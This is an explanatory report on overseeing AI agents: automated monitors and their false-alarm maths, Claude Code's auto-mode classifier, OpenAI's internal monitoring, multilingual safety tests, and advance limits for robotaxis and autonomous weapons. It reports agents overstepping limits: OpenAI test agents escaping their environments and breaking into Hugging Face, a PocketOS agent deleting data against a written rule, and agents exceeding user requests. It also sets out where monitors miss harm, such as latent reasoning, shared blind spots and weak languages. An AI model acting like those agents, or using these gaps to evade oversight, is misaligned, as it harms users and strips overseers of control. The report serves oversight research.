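A company can reduce the number of actions that people must check in advance by making more actions reversible. After Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions, a mistaken deletion could still be reversed if somebody noticed it within two days.

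## Using automated monitors to watch agents

An automated monitor is software, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. It can read every action, so people only need to look at the ones it flags. Companies can also watch agents far more closely than they watch their staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that agents leave extensive logs, and that monitoring people continuously would be neither practical nor socially acceptable.

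### What a monitor reads

Actions are the easiest thing to monitor, because the harness has to carry them out. If the kitchen company's agent tries to pay a supplier that nobody has approved, the payment request is enough to raise an alarm. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes watching actions alone as a floor for oversight. This kind of monitoring works when an action is obviously harmful, but it would do badly on the innocent-looking invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

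A monitor can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task. An order for 400 motors may look normal, while the chain of thought shows that the agent questioned the stock count but used it anyway. Taylor and colleagues consider this text currently the most informative source, even though it isn't always accurate.

Some monitors read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it turns input text into output. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that developers train to recognise a particular pattern in those numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into readable text.

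Finally, when one agent gives part of its job to another, the second agent's monitor may see only the instruction and mistake it for a request from the user. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It then checks the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

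### Blocking an action or reporting it later

A monitor typically scores each action or stretch of work on how suspicious it looks, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones.

Some monitors block an action before it takes effect. Others work offline, reviewing the record afterwards and sending suspicious cases to people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the two separately when describing how the company watches its own agents. Only a blocking monitor could have prevented the nine-second PocketOS deletion. But a blocking monitor delays the agent while it decides, and each false alarm stops legitimate work. An offline monitor has time to review a whole night's record, and may detect that 50 orders rely on the same wrong motor count.

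### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Each day it flags nine of the ten harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones. At two minutes each, checking the flagged actions takes about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people.

Only one alarm in 557 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

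bd / (bd + (1 − b)a)

where b is the share of actions that are harmful, known as the base rate, d is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and a is the false alarm rate. When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on a. A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would still raise 5,000 false alarms. For half of this company's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

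The monitor saves a lot of work, since reviewing all one million actions would take over 33,000 hours. But reviewing its alarms is the kind of job in which people stop paying attention. If the reviewers recognised harm only as often as the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment, they would catch about one of the nine harmful actions they review. Error rates may also vary with the language an agent works in, so a company-wide average can hide higher error rates in some languages.

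### What a second tier changes

Companies reduce false alarms by putting monitors in tiers. A monitor that is cheap to run checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one, and a person reviews only the cases that still look suspicious. For example, a company might add a stronger model that recognises 90% of the harmful actions it receives and dismisses 95% of the harmless ones.

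| | Harmful actions caught per day | False alarms per day | Human review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tier | 9 of 10 | About 5,000 | 167 hours |
| Two tiers | 8.1 of 10 | About 250 | 8.6 hours |

One person can now do most of the work of 21 people, but the company misses almost one more harmful action a day. It could catch some of these by making the first tier more sensitive and paying for the second tier to check more cases.

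The time saved also depends on the two models making different mistakes. If they tend to flag the same harmless actions, the second might dismiss only half of the false alarms, and people would still have about 84 hours of review a day.

Shared misses are more dangerous. The second tier cannot catch harmful actions that the first one misses, because it never sees them. The company could have both monitors read everything and respond if either raises an alarm. If each missed 10% of harmful actions independently, both would miss only 1%. If they missed the same 10%, the second monitor would add cost but no protection. The company might not find out, because an action that both monitors miss raises no alarm. Taylor, the lead author of the AISI study, says that one of the questions most worth researching is which monitors are likely to fail together.

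*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a first check that Anthropic uses to find people misusing Claude. After each response, a short added instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation, giving the type of harm, a priority score and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

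Those percentages compare one monitor with another, so a harmful conversation that both missed would not lower them. But the two monitors do not miss all the same things. Since June, the check has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode, the automated check that became the default in Claude Code in August 2026, is a blocking monitor. Claude can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of new agents, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them.

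The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's work, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
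|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent making 4,800 harmless tool calls in a night would still be blocked about 19 times, which is almost enough to leave it waiting for the user until morning.

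The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that they cannot bias the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans the results for such instructions and warns Claude about them. When Anthropic gave the classifier everything, it did worse on cases of overreach. With tool calls alone, it missed fewer of these cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The drawback of the chosen design is that the classifier sometimes can't tell whether Claude looked up a detail or made it up.

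The rules treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. They also block agents from searching for access tokens to use. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly labelled the action as approved by the user. For example, a programmer who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a buyer who tells an agent to sort out the steel order has not necessarily agreed to cancel the contract. Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

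### How auto mode compares with people

In the experiment where testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands (937 of 1,053). Willison notes that it would not have prevented the other 11%.

The results also show that a second reviewer may add little. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only six. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers would presumably have added more, but these were paid professionals who knew they were being evaluated.

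Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

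Outside tests were mostly favourable. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested the improved version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

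Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions planted in web pages and other material could make agents do harm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no monitor, so there was little for auto mode to prevent. A monitor had a much clearer effect in OpenAI's Codex, where automatic review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that review.

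Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who had switched off permission checks, but Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's internal monitoring is meant to detect agents that act without authorisation inside the company, so that people can step in before an incident escalates. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of five layers: activation probes, a model that reviews agents' work, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and, finally, a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system.

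In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI believes the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

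Nobody can confirm what a monitor would have done, but if OpenAI is right, the main failure was in coverage, meaning the share of agents' work that a monitor reads. If a monitor watches only half of the agents and catches 90% of their harmful actions, it will catch 45% of the harm overall. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on a three-week outside test of the system as it stood that month. The test examined the system's coverage and found several new vulnerabilities.

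Outsiders have struggled to judge how well such systems work overall. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, criticises what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their monitors. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but employees may notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks reach a person after later filters discard some. In the two-tier example, nine harmful actions are flagged but only about eight reach a person.

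GovAI wants companies to publish the share of agents' work that they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time it takes to detect an attack. The simulated attacks would have to resemble real ones. A company that publishes only its first monitor's catch rate could leave out most of the ways the system can fail.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed regular figures on how well people oversee agents' actions, and promised to give outside evaluators access to internal data (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators to work inside AI developers and test whether monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect a serious incident and are trustworthy. Trustworthiness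 matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a fault in the agents could also affect the monitors.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that they could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected making them hard to stop to become easier within months. METR acknowledges that the companies could redact information and could withdraw from the assessment without any announcement.

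### How monitoring could get worse

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, nonprofits and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They found that current oversight methods largely work well but depend on features of today's AI systems that may not last. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.

Monitoring depends on features of AI models that could change. For example, future models might store their memories, or communicate with one another, as lists of numbers instead of text. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. Developers don't routinely measure many of these features, so they could lose some of their ability to oversee models without noticing.

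The experts disagreed about several of these risks, including latent reasoning, in which a model reasons entirely in its internal numbers and writes none of it down. If developers adopt that design widely, they will lose the written reasoning that Taylor and colleagues consider the most informative source.

It is an open question whether monitoring and controlling an agent's actions could prevent harm without reading its reasoning. If so, developers would need less evidence beforehand that a model is trustworthy. AISI describes controls such as blocking a suspicious action, having the model try again and rolling back what it did. Irreversible actions can't be rolled back, so they have to be blocked before they happen, and auto mode's 17% miss rate shows how much a monitor can still let through.

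The experts also disagreed about tests that give a model a staged opportunity to misbehave, because it is unclear how well its behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour in real use. Some hope that developers can train models to be honest about their own actions, but others doubt that this honesty would carry over from training to real work.

Evidence published since then suggests that written reasoning is already becoming less useful to monitors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control what they write. Stronger base models and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could improve the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability,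 but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors may therefore lose much of the information they get from written reasoning, even if developers never adopt latent reasoning.

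Taylor and colleagues advise developers to use several kinds of monitoring at once and to keep the most informative sources out of training. If a developer trains a model until its written reasoning no longer sets off the monitor, the reasoning may look harmless while the model's behaviour stays the same. They also recommend keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible.

Reading activations directly could replace some of what monitors lose. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more broadly that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers still poorly understand how well they work.

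## Oversight across languages and local conditions

A monitor's overall catch rate can hide a language in which it works badly. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in an agent's main languages, which make up 90% of its work, and 60% in the smaller languages that make up the rest. If harmful actions are equally common in both, the overall rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 900 are in the main languages, and the monitor misses 45 of them. The other 100 are in the smaller languages, and it misses 40 of those. The smaller languages therefore account for 10% of the harmful actions but 47% of the misses, and a harmful action in a smaller language is eight times as likely to go undetected.

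A developer that tracks only the overall catch rate has little reason to close this gap. Raising the catch rate in the main languages from 95% to 97% adds 1.8 points to the overall rate, as much as raising it in the smaller languages from 60% to 78%. The gap is also hard to measure if the developer tests languages in proportion to their use. A test with 250 harmful actions would include only 25 in the smaller languages. If the monitor caught 15 of them, its true catch rate there could plausibly be from 41% to 77%.

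### The joint test of agents in nine languages

The international network of AI safety institutes, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, tested how safely agents behave in different languages and published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in full.

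The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. All the tasks involved a risk of fraud or of leaking sensitive information, and the agents worked with simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction that the agent was supposed to ignore. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily carry out unsafely, such as posting a set of messages when one of them contained a password.

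Two models attempted every task, a larger commercial one and a smaller open one. Fluent speakers then judged whether each had passed.

| Language | Larger agent passed | Smaller agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |

In Telugu, the larger agent scored about 25 points lower than in English, and the smaller one about 10 points lower. Each agent attempted each task only once, so gaps of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance. The larger agent's gaps in Korean and Telugu are less likely to be. The smaller agent did better in French than in English, so English was not always the safest language.

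Korea's institute tested agents on the same tasks in English and Korean. Fifty of the 112 runs that passed in English failed in Korean, while only 9 of the 127 that failed in English passed in Korean. The agents tended to carry out Korean requests directly, whereas in English they more often asked the user for clarification or confirmation. A company that relies on an agent's questions to involve people at the right moment may therefore get fewer questions in Korean.

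The pass rates also depend on both safety and skill. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller agent scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspects that the agents were less able to follow planted instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. On harmless tasks, lack of skill lowered the pass rate, because an agent failed if it could not use its tools. The models are well over a year old, and newer ones could score higher or lower for either reason, so a company should repeat its tests in each language when it changes models.

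Good results from a chatbot are weak evidence about an agent in the same language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's previous exercise, which tested two chat models in ten languages. Safety in every language was within about 10–15% of the English results. The agents' best pass rates were lower than the chat models' results in their weakest category, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

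### Why results differ from place to place

Models learn from text, which is much scarcer in some languages than in others. French makes up 4.3% of the pages in a recent version of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often use for training. Farsi has more than 110 million speakers but too little rich and varied text for training large models, according to Canada's institute. The institute also cites a general-knowledge test in which models did more than 30% worse in Telugu than in their best language. A monitor built on such a model is likely to be weak in the same languages as the agent it monitors.

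Matching names across scripts is a more mundane problem. In the joint test, agents sometimes converted names from Telugu script into Latin letters, and a tool that needed an exact match then found nothing. Suppose the kitchen company's agent orders steel from a supplier in Hyderabad, where many people speak Telugu. A monitor that compares payments with a list of approved suppliers could fail to match the name in the same way and block a payment to a firm the company has used for years.

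Payment systems differ too. When Singapore's institute adapted tasks for Hindi, it replaced some mentions of IBANs, a bank account format common in Europe, with UPI, India's instant payment system. A monitor that recognises bank details by their IBAN format would miss an agent leaking a supplier's UPI details.

The buyer in this example can't read Telugu, and an approval gate is of little use if the buyer doesn't understand what the agent is asking. The agent could translate the supplier's message, but if it has misread the delivery terms, its translation will probably contain the same error. A translation from a different model would be a better check. Even fluent reviewers can struggle with the records. Canada's institute found that mixing Farsi, which runs from right to left, with program code, which runs from left to right, made the reviewers' work much harder. People who can review several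 languages are also scarce and expensive, as *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

Local law and custom affect what counts as harm. For example, the institutes found it hard to agree on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without first removing details that identify the patient. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* recommended setting the threshold for "harmful" through consultation so that it fits each country's expectations. Participants from nine countries also listed their main concerns about bias separately for each country.

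Companies may not know which laws to build into a monitor. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe AI rules as increasingly fragmented and say that firms working across borders can be unsure which ones apply.

### How reliable AI graders were

Two further models graded the same runs: a large commercial model and a smaller open model whose developer says it supports only English. The institutes compared the models' verdicts with those of people. The table gives the share of runs on which each model's verdict on whether the agent had passed differed from the human one.

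| Language | Larger grader, fraud | Larger grader, leaks | Smaller grader, fraud | Smaller grader, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 52% | 45% | 65% |

Tossing a coin would produce disagreement about half the time, so some of these verdicts were worth very little. The Mandarin figures for leaks are high partly because Mandarin had more runs that people could not classify. The network's overall figures exclude such runs and range from 15% to 36% across languages for the larger grader and from 23% to 41% for the smaller one. Mandarin is one of the world's most widely spoken languages, so having many speakers does not guarantee reliable grading.

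The graders were usually more lenient than people. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for what it had already done, but some graders passed it. In Mandarin, however, both graders were stricter than people. A company using these models as monitors would therefore tend to miss harm in most languages but get too many false alarms in Mandarin. Changing the alarm threshold for all languages at once could not fix both problems. Grades for the same task could also differ by language. In one fraud task, people judged that the agents had done harm in both English and Telugu, but the smaller grader failed the English run and passed the Telugu one.

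A grader may disagree with people in English too. Japan's institute looked at harmless requests that could lead to a leak. On these tasks, one grader passed 72% of an agent's English runs, while people passed 28%. In Japanese, the grader passed 48% and people passed 35%.

Researchers seldom study AI judges outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mentioned AI judges. Only 33 used them in multilingual settings or in languages with little training data, and only one of those combined the verdicts of several judges. The survey also found a tendency to trust the judges too much.

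Filters built to detect harmful prompts may do better. Canada's institute ran the joint test's prompts through Granite Guardian, a small model that classifies prompts as harmful or safe. It flagged 99% of the fraud prompts in Telugu and 100% in Farsi, and 96.5% of the prompts about sensitive information in both languages. But the institute did not report a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how much harmless work the filter would block. A filter that checks only the user's prompt would also miss cases where an agent responds to a harmless request with a harmful action.

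### Local tests, reviewers and complaints

The obvious remedy is to test an agent under local conditions before launch. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting each prompt to the local language and culture, since translating an English test is not enough. A test of the kitchen company's agent would use real supplier names in their original script, local payment systems and the documents that Indian suppliers send.

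The test should also examine how the agent reached its result. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and looked for five kinds of data leak. Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled data along the way, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). A local test that checked only whether the new employee had an account would miss the mishandled data.

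Developers should then publish results for each language. The network's first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk, which in the opening example would mean reporting the 60% as well as the 91.5%. To measure that 60% to within about six points, a developer would need about 250 harmful test cases in the smaller languages alone. The guide also advises checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Such a sample would have to include every language in which the grader is used. The guide does not cover tests of agents, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will give them particular attention.

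Local reviewers can provide those human judgements. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) describes one method, in which three native speakers per language check the system's output alongside an AI judge. An odd number of reviewers lets a majority settle disagreements. After launch, the kitchen company could send orders in Telugu to a colleague who reads the language and can cancel them.

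People outside the company may notice an error first. A steel supplier that receives an order for ten times the usual quantity will probably find it odd, while the buyer may not check the order until morning. The company could give its suppliers a contact who speaks their language and has the authority to pause the agent. It should also record the language and country of each complaint, since a cluster from one place could reveal a weakness that is not visible in the average.

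Most complaints arrive after an action has taken effect, and people can only complain about harm they know of. A person may never find out that an agent leaked their bank details, for example. A low number of complaints may also mean only that few people know where to send them. The joint tests did not examine complaint channels, so the case for these channels rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

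### Whether local testing slows access

Requiring tests in each language could delay AI in the countries the tests are meant to protect. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If every language adds to the cost of a launch, a developer may leave small markets until last or skip them. People there would then avoid the agent's risks but also lose its benefits.

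Grading is a modest amount of work for a large developer. The joint test produced 312 runs per language, which one person could grade in 52 hours at ten minutes each. Translation would take longer, because the institutes found that machine translations of tasks and tools needed careful human review. Countries could share much of this work. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so one set of translated tasks could serve all three, with additions for each country's laws and payment systems. The workload would be a much stronger objection if each country insisted on its own complete test.

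Developers can also delay the riskiest tools instead of the whole product. An agent that only reads and drafts could launch in Telugu straight away, then gain the ability to send orders or make payments after passing local tests. Until then, people would get most of the benefit, and mistakes would usually lead to a bad draft rather than lost money.

Launching an agent without local tests doesn't give people equal access, because it can fail more often in some languages than in others. On the tasks about sensitive information, the larger agent failed for technical reasons about 14% of the time in Telugu and 1.3% in English. Local testing would show the developer which failures to fix, including in countries whose regulators lack the staff to look for them.

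## Limits set in advance on place and duration: driverless cars and autonomous weapons

When nobody can supervise each action a system takes, people can still decide beforehand where it may act, for how long and on what. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this anticipatory oversight. Driverless cars and autonomous weapons already operate within such limits, and their record shows where the limits work and fail.

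### Why some oversight has to come first

In reactive oversight, people respond to what a system is doing or has done. Baum and colleagues argue that this leads to a dilemma with agents. If a person reviews every action, there is little point in delegating the work, but if they look only at overall patterns, they see a harmful one only after it has done harm.

One example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a scheduling conflict or an unimportant topic. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so over a week most of the meetings it declines are with students. The group leader would never have agreed to that, yet no single refusal looks wrong. The same agent forwards a confidential, unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a good reason, until it has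 circulated widely.

Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write down, before the agent starts, its purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The group leader might tell the agent never to forward unpublished work, to protect time for students, and to ask before refusing a third student in one week. After each stretch of work, the leader reads the record and revises the instructions. People still intervene during the work, but under conditions they chose earlier.

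The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because a person can review selected actions, such as irreversible ones, instead of every action. But somebody has to choose those actions in advance, so selective review supports combining the two kinds of oversight.

Baum and colleagues give a philosophical account and did not test whether written limits reduce harm. Yan's experiment with standing permission rules is a reason for caution, since people who set rules in advance blocked fewer of the agent's overreaching actions than those who judged each action. Baum and colleagues also concede that written limits and regular inspections can become a formality that satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. Limits also need enforcement, since an agent can ignore a written rule, as the one at PocketOS did.

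### How a driverless car's limits work

The main limit on a driverless car is its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker has designed it to drive. The domain can specify streets, speeds, times of day and weather. In California, a company must describe this domain when it applies for a permit, and the permit allows the cars to drive only within it.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. If a car's software needs help with a particular situation, it can send a question to remote "fleet response" staff, who answer it, according to Aaj TV's *Waymo’s outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. One employee can serve many cars because most cars need no help at any given moment.

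Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program driverless cars to stop and request remote help when they cannot determine what to do. Stopping is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but much less safe when many cars do it at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, according to Hoodline (2025). The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets and at intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

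The cars were programmed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would occasionally send a remote employee a request to confirm its choice, and the power cut caused what the company called "a concentrated spike" in these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

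As the blackout continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later announced an update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started.

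The limit on place did not help, because the cars were on streets where they were allowed to drive, but conditions there had changed. As well as drawing a boundary on a map in advance, a company has to specify the conditions in which permission to drive lapses, such as a power cut across a whole district.

The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it could also weaken oversight by making staff harder to reach when the cars needed more help. An earthquake or a flood could do the same on a larger scale, and stopped cars might then block fire engines and people trying to leave.

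### Why enough staff on average can be too few

Press reports in 2026 said Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty, some of them abroad, for about 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. These figures date from after the power cut and cover the whole company, so they don't show how many people were helping cars in San Francisco that day. But with so few staff per car, some cars may have to wait if many need help at once.

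Suppose each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes one minute. The fleet then needs 3,000 minutes of help an hour, which occupies 50 of the 70 staff. If the requests arrive independently, all 70 will be busy less than 1% of the time, and hardly any car will have to wait.

Now suppose every car sends four requests an hour. Answering promptly would take 200 staff, but the 70 on duty can handle only 4,200 requests an hour. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then about 1,950 of the 3,000 cars are standing still. On average, a car drives for 15 minutes and then waits for 28.

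Trouble in just one city can cause this. Suppose 800 of the cars are in a city with a power cut, and each needs help every five minutes. Those cars alone need 160 staff, and the other 2,200 still need 37. If the staff answer requests in the order they arrive, cars in other cities will have to wait too.

The ratio of 43 cars to one person works only while the cars get into difficulty at different times. The company could employ 200 people, but 150 of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Making the cars request help less often, as Waymo's update may do, would cost less. The company could also decide in advance when to limit service, for example by taking no new passengers in a city once 60 of its 70 staff are busy. That threshold would limit the number of cars that could get stuck, without anyone having to recognise a disaster as it began.

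More staff would not have solved every problem on the street. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who treat each car as a separate case may spend time on one that cannot move until the car in front of it does, so somebody has to look at the whole street and work out which car to free first.

### California's emergency orders

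California now lets emergency officials change where driverless cars may go while they are on the road. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, officials can send a company a geofencing message, which marks an area on the map. The company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. State rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

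These rules suit a house fire or a police operation, where officials know which streets they need clear. They would help less in a power cut across a third of a city. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the company's instruction to its cars. A car may take much longer to leave, especially if it has lost its connection or another car is blocking it. The 30-second limit applies only to calls from officials, and a stranded car's request for help goes into a different queue.

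Koopman argued after the power cut that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the stoppage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. A useful test would measure how long cars wait when a large share of the fleet requests remote assistance at the same time, since an average over a normal month would not show these delays.

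### Weapons that select their own targets

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon faces a harder version of the same problem, because a wrong strike can't be undone. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after a person activates them. The weapon compares what its sensors detect, such as heat, shape or a radar signal, with a general description of a target, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

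Some of these weapons are old and simple. The ICRC counts landmines among them, along with ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles and some drones that circle an area while searching for a target. Apart from mines, militaries have mostly used them cautiously. They typically target missiles, radars and warships, and most operate where there are no civilians. A person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can call off an attack.

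That supervision depends on a communications link, which an enemy has good reason to jam. Once the link is lost, the operator can't cancel a strike, and the only human judgement left is the one the commander made when activating the weapon. The ICRC says commanders must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for any changes they could reasonably foresee.

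This becomes much harder as the area and duration grow. Suppose civilian trucks that resemble the target enter an area at a rate of one an hour for every 10 square kilometres. A weapon that searches within one kilometre for 15 minutes has about an 8% chance of encountering one. If it searches within five kilometres for four hours, the commander should expect it to encounter about 31. The expected number is 400 times as high because the search lasts 16 times as long and covers 25 times the area, which grows with the square of the radius.

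The commander's information also gets older. A civilian bus might carry soldiers to the front in the morning, which can make it a lawful target, and carry only civilians by the afternoon. A soldier can surrender or lose consciousness within seconds. The ICRC considers tanks, warships and military radars easier cases because their status rarely changes between activation and a strike.

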